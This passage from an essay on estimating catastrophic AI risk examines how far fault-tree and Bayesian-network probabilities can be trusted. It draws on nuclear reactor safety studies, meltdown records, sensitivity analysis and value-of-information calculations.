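Neither approach handles feedback between attackers and defenders well. Dependence between inputs is also a problem, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence. They consider this rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

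Scenario-based models can still help show that an AI is over a damage threshold, but they are less useful for showing that it is under one. Suppose a government sets a limit of $1 billion of extra damage a year. If nine scenarios add up to $1.2 billion, and the estimates are right, the AI is over the limit, since missing scenarios could only add to the total. If they add up to $700 million, the AI could still be over the limit, and an analyst would need an upper bound on the damage from the missing scenarios to rule that out.

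The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence in an estimate. But the models also need different sources. The Analytica and bow-tie models both rely on Carlsmith's report, so an error in it could affect both.

Models that disagree about the size of a risk might still agree about which measure would reduce it most, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that this agreement may matter more for decisions than agreement about the size. But a ranking can also mislead if it leaves out an important measure. In the bow-tie model's sensitivity test, better alignment techniques reduced the risk by 10.5%, more than any other group of barriers tested. The analysts did not test limits on computing power, which appear in as many paths as alignment techniques. Based on the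 model's own numbers, stronger limits would reduce the risk by about 11.5%.

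## How far can the resulting probability be trusted, and what is it good for?

Nobody can check the predicted probability of a global catastrophe against a record of such catastrophes. The closest substitute is to check predictions about reactor meltdowns. Since the 1970s, analysts have used fault trees and event trees to predict how often meltdowns will occur, and several have occurred in that time.

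### The review of the first reactor study

In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven specialists, including past critics and defenders of the *Reactor Safety Study*, to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound and that the Commission should use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty, generally by a large amount.

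The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study treated common causes inadequately, and its team could not show that the causes it left out were unimportant. Both problems could make the risk estimate too low. But the study also gave no credit for operators improvising during an accident, as they had in the Browns Ferry fire, and it often used cautious values for uncertain inputs. These choices would make the estimate too high. The reviewers could not measure the errors, so they could not say which were larger.

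One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that analysts could use trees to show with high confidence that the true meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which could rule out only rates above roughly one in 100 per reactor-year. Von Hippel's doubt also applies to any model that puts the risk of a global catastrophe far below what history alone can establish.

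Some in the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimates that the study's error ranges were 13 times too small, which supports the reviewers' main criticism.

The Commission accepted the review. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress, it said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission's staff could still use the trees to compare one accident sequence or design with another.

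### Counting the meltdowns

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared predictions with about 15,000 reactor-years of experience. Guidelines call for at most one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one in 100,000 at new plants. At the stricter rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.15 damaged cores, with an 86% chance of none. Wheatley and colleagues counted five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011.

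People disagree about whether five is the right number. The same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so one could count them as a single accident. Some would also leave out Chernobyl because Western reactors have a different design. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes this as a common reaction to accidents abroad, where people answer that they don't build or operate their reactors that way.

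The choice matters a great deal. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, these are the chances of seeing at least as many in 15,000 reactor-years:

| What is counted | Number | If the rate is 1 in 100,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor | 5 | 1 in 1.8 million | 2% |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 19% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1% | 44% |

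The first row makes the predictions look worse than it should, because the Fukushima reactors did not fail independently. The last row makes them look too good, because it leaves out Chernobyl but still counts the years that similar reactors ran safely. Even so, one in 100,000 is hard to believe as an average for the whole period. One in 10,000 is plausible if Fukushima counts as a single accident.

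Other counts differ because they include different reactors. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years, or less than one per 6,000. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, many of them at experimental reactors, which gives one per 1,900. It explains that this figure overstates the present risk because most of the ten happened in the industry's early years, and engineers and regulators have learned from them.

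Wheatley and colleagues estimated how the risk has changed by using precursors, which are incidents that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. An incident that had a 10% chance of damaging the core counts as a tenth of an accident, as in Gordon Woo's proposal for near misses.

By this method, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which makes current predictions of below one in 10,000 for American plants look reasonable. But the regulator's analysis of precursors put the rate for 1969–1979 at about one in 430, which is 40 times the one in 17,000 in the 1974 draft of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study's trees therefore probably underestimated the rate for reactors of that time.

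Precursors are only a partly independent check, because analysts use the same kind of tree to judge how close each incident came to disaster. But they do show how much the trees leave out, since the regulator's models did not include 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Those models came after decades of work on a machine that people had designed and could inspect, so a first model of an AI catastrophe probably leaves out more.

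### The chance that the model is wrong

A missing cause is one way for a whole model to be unsound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider what this possibility does to very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. The number at the end of a calculation is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. But the theory may be false, the model may not fit the situation, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

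P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 and has a 90% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the analyst would put the risk at 0.05. The total is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about six times the model's answer. Some 85% of this total comes from the case in which the model is unsound.

More precise inputs would therefore change the total very little. If better data halved the model's estimate to 0.0005, the total would fall only to 0.0055. If a review instead halved the chance that the model is unsound, the total would fall to about 0.0035.

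The possibility that a model is unsound matters most when the model gives a very low risk, and has much less effect on large probabilities. The joined network for the technology example gave 7.2%. If it has the same 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk is the same 5% if it is, the total is 7.0%.

The 0.05 is hard to choose because the analyst has to judge the risk without the model. A figure of 0.5 would make the total about 5%, while 0.002 would make it 0.1%, almost the same as the model's answer. A flawed model can also overstate the risk. Ord and his co-authors' argument shows that a tiny probability needs an extremely reliable model behind it, but it can't show that the true risk is large.

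### Rating the methods

If some methods are more reliable than others, the choice of method affects how likely a model is to be sound. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, and utility is how much the results help people make and explain decisions. The other two criteria are how well a method deals with uncertainty and how accessible it is to small research groups. These are half of their ratings:

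| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

They rated Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and uncertainty because networks can represent dependence and be updated with new evidence. But they warned that when evidence is sparse, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with. They were also less sure of the utility ratings for both methods, since an inaccurate model could mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence.

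The ratings are informal, and they describe what a method can do when people use it well. An analyst can still draw a network and then assume that everything in it is independent. The bow-tie model of losing control of AI produced a very narrow interval because it made this assumption.

Seth Baum, who helped build several of the models of nuclear war and superintelligence, replied to the paper. In his summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he wrote that the methods rated as giving the best results are also the hardest to use. He also questioned whether a number is always necessary, arguing that people should take any action that reduces a risk and has no downside, whatever the size of the risk.

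Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept the trade-off but argue that researchers could easily do better on both sides of it. Their first paper gives examples that take almost no effort, such as explaining one's reasoning and stating how uncertain one is. They think researchers avoid this mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty can make an expert seem less credible. They recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use one set of words for how probable something is and another for how much confidence the evidence justifies. An analyst could then write "about 5%, with low confidence".

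### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such records exist for catastrophic AI risks, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Participants in their workshop could not agree on what level of validation would be both achievable and sufficient, but they proposed several partial checks.

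**Sensitivity analysis** shows which inputs matter. The analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates. In the joined network for the technology example, which gives 7.2%, the results are:

| Input | Original value | Risk if halved | Risk if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 0.2 | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Accident after early arrival | 0.35 | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| Misuse | 0.1 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
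| Accident after late arrival | 0.05 | 7.1% | 7.4% |

A large error in the last input would hardly matter, so the analyst should ask experts about early arrival first. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least consistent, but it could still be wrong, because changing the inputs cannot reveal a missing cause.

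Modellers can test the diagram itself by comparing it with rival structures. In the technology example, different assumptions about dependence gave answers from 5.6% to 11.2%, although the average probabilities were the same.

Jackson and colleagues point out that weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted the weather well. Models of catastrophe have no comparable record, so an analyst would have to choose the weights by judgement. Showing each model's result separately seems more honest than averaging them.

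**Forecasts of intermediate events** can partly test a model within a few years. Suppose one model implies an 80% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and another implies 20%. If the accident happens, the odds favouring the first model over the second quadruple. Like the conditional-tree questions, though, this would not test the steps from an accident to a catastrophe.

Researchers can test some steps in a model by experiment. AI companies already run "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI helps novices with a task such as hacking. Suppose a model assumes that AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40%. If a trial with 200 people in each group finds 20% without AI and 22% with it, the assumption is very probably wrong for that task. Jackson and colleagues would compare the model with the trial results before adding those results to the model, because afterwards the model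 would match them automatically.

In **independent rebuilding**, two teams build the model separately, as in the search for missing causes. Where their models differ, the teams can trace the difference to particular choices. Each team has to publish enough detail for the other to follow its work. Lewis and colleagues called the reactor study "inscrutable" and thought this had made it very hard to review. Later reactor models are no easier to check. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Models of global catastrophe are far smaller, so rebuilding one is realistic.

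The reviewers also need to be independent. Workshop participants thought an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to. They wanted modellers to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The modellers can then see which numbers are out of date when, for example, a company releases a much more capable AI.

### Choosing between policies

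A comparison between two policies can be right even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. The *Reactor Safety Study* found that problems with a check valve contributed more than anything else to the probability of a meltdown in one type of reactor. The affected plants had dealt with these problems by 1978, which was worth doing whether the true rate of meltdowns was one in 17,000 or one in 430.

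Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission had otherwise made too little use of such findings. Its research and inspections did not adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error, both of which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island six months later.

The total still matters for deciding how much to spend. Consider again the government that can delay the technology for 20 units or fund safety research for 10, when a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The network might be right, or it might make every probability of catastrophe three times too high. The table gives the expected loss plus the cost of the policy:

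| Policy | Network is right | True risk is a third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.2 | 24.1 | 48.1 |
| Delay | 61.9 | 34.0 | 47.9 |
| Research | 57.3 | 25.8 | 41.5 |
| Both | 59.5 | 39.8 | 49.6 |

Delay reduces the risk more than research in both columns, so the error doesn't change that ranking. But it does change the best choice, because the government should fund research if the network's estimate is right and do nothing if the true risk is a third of that estimate.

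#### What is better information worth?

If the government considers the two columns equally likely, it should fund research, with an expected total of 41.5. Suppose a study could show for certain which column is true. The government would then fund research in the first case and do nothing in the second, for an average total of (57.3 + 24.1)/2 = 40.7. The **value of information** is the best expected total without the study minus the best expected total with it, which here is 0.8 units.

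A less reliable study would be worth even less. If it were right 80% of the time, a result of "the risk is a third" would still leave a 20% chance that the network is right. The expected total would then be 33.7 for doing nothing and 32.1 for research. The government would fund research whatever the study found, so the study would be worthless. It would have value only if it were right at least about 90% of the time.

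By contrast, a perfect forecast of whether the technology would arrive early was worth 22 units in the same network, because it would often change the decision. Analysts can use such calculations to decide which uncertainties to study. Beard and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Anthony Barrett applies the idea to global catastrophic risks. The result depends on the model, however, and a study that revealed a cause missing from the model could be worth far more than calculated.

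### Does a number help or mislead?

People who favour putting numbers on catastrophes argue that it makes disagreements specific. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies were deadlocked for decades over California's old offshore oil platforms. A model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and options. Eventually 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan, which California made law almost unanimously.

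The example shows that a model can help opponents negotiate, but removing oil platforms is an easier subject than AI catastrophe. People have removed platforms before, and they can measure the cost and the effect on fish. Sceptics and worried experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of more than a hundred, and no similar measurement will settle their disagreement.

Critics worry that a probability conceals the judgements behind it. *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract definitions and tools often hide moral and empirical assumptions, and that these assumptions affect which risks people prioritise and which policies they recommend. For example, a reader who sees "5%" may not know that somebody had to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

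The *Reactor Safety Study* shows how this can happen even when the analysts are conscientious. The Commission's 1975 press release put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year, and the Commission's chairman called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate". According to Lewis and colleagues, the public and policymakers mostly read the executive summary, which did not emphasise the uncertainty enough and was easy to misuse.

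People who leave out the number are still making a judgement about the probability, though. A government that ignores a risk because nobody has quantified it is acting as if the probability were low. A vague phrase such as "a serious possibility" is also harder to criticise than 5%, because readers can't tell what evidence would count against it.

Jackson and colleagues think that rough or incomplete estimates may be good enough for choosing which safeguard to improve first, but not for certifying that an AI is safe. Baum says that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the probability it produces.

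People can learn from the analysis only if they see it. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to stop sending out the *Reactor Safety Study* without the review that criticised it.
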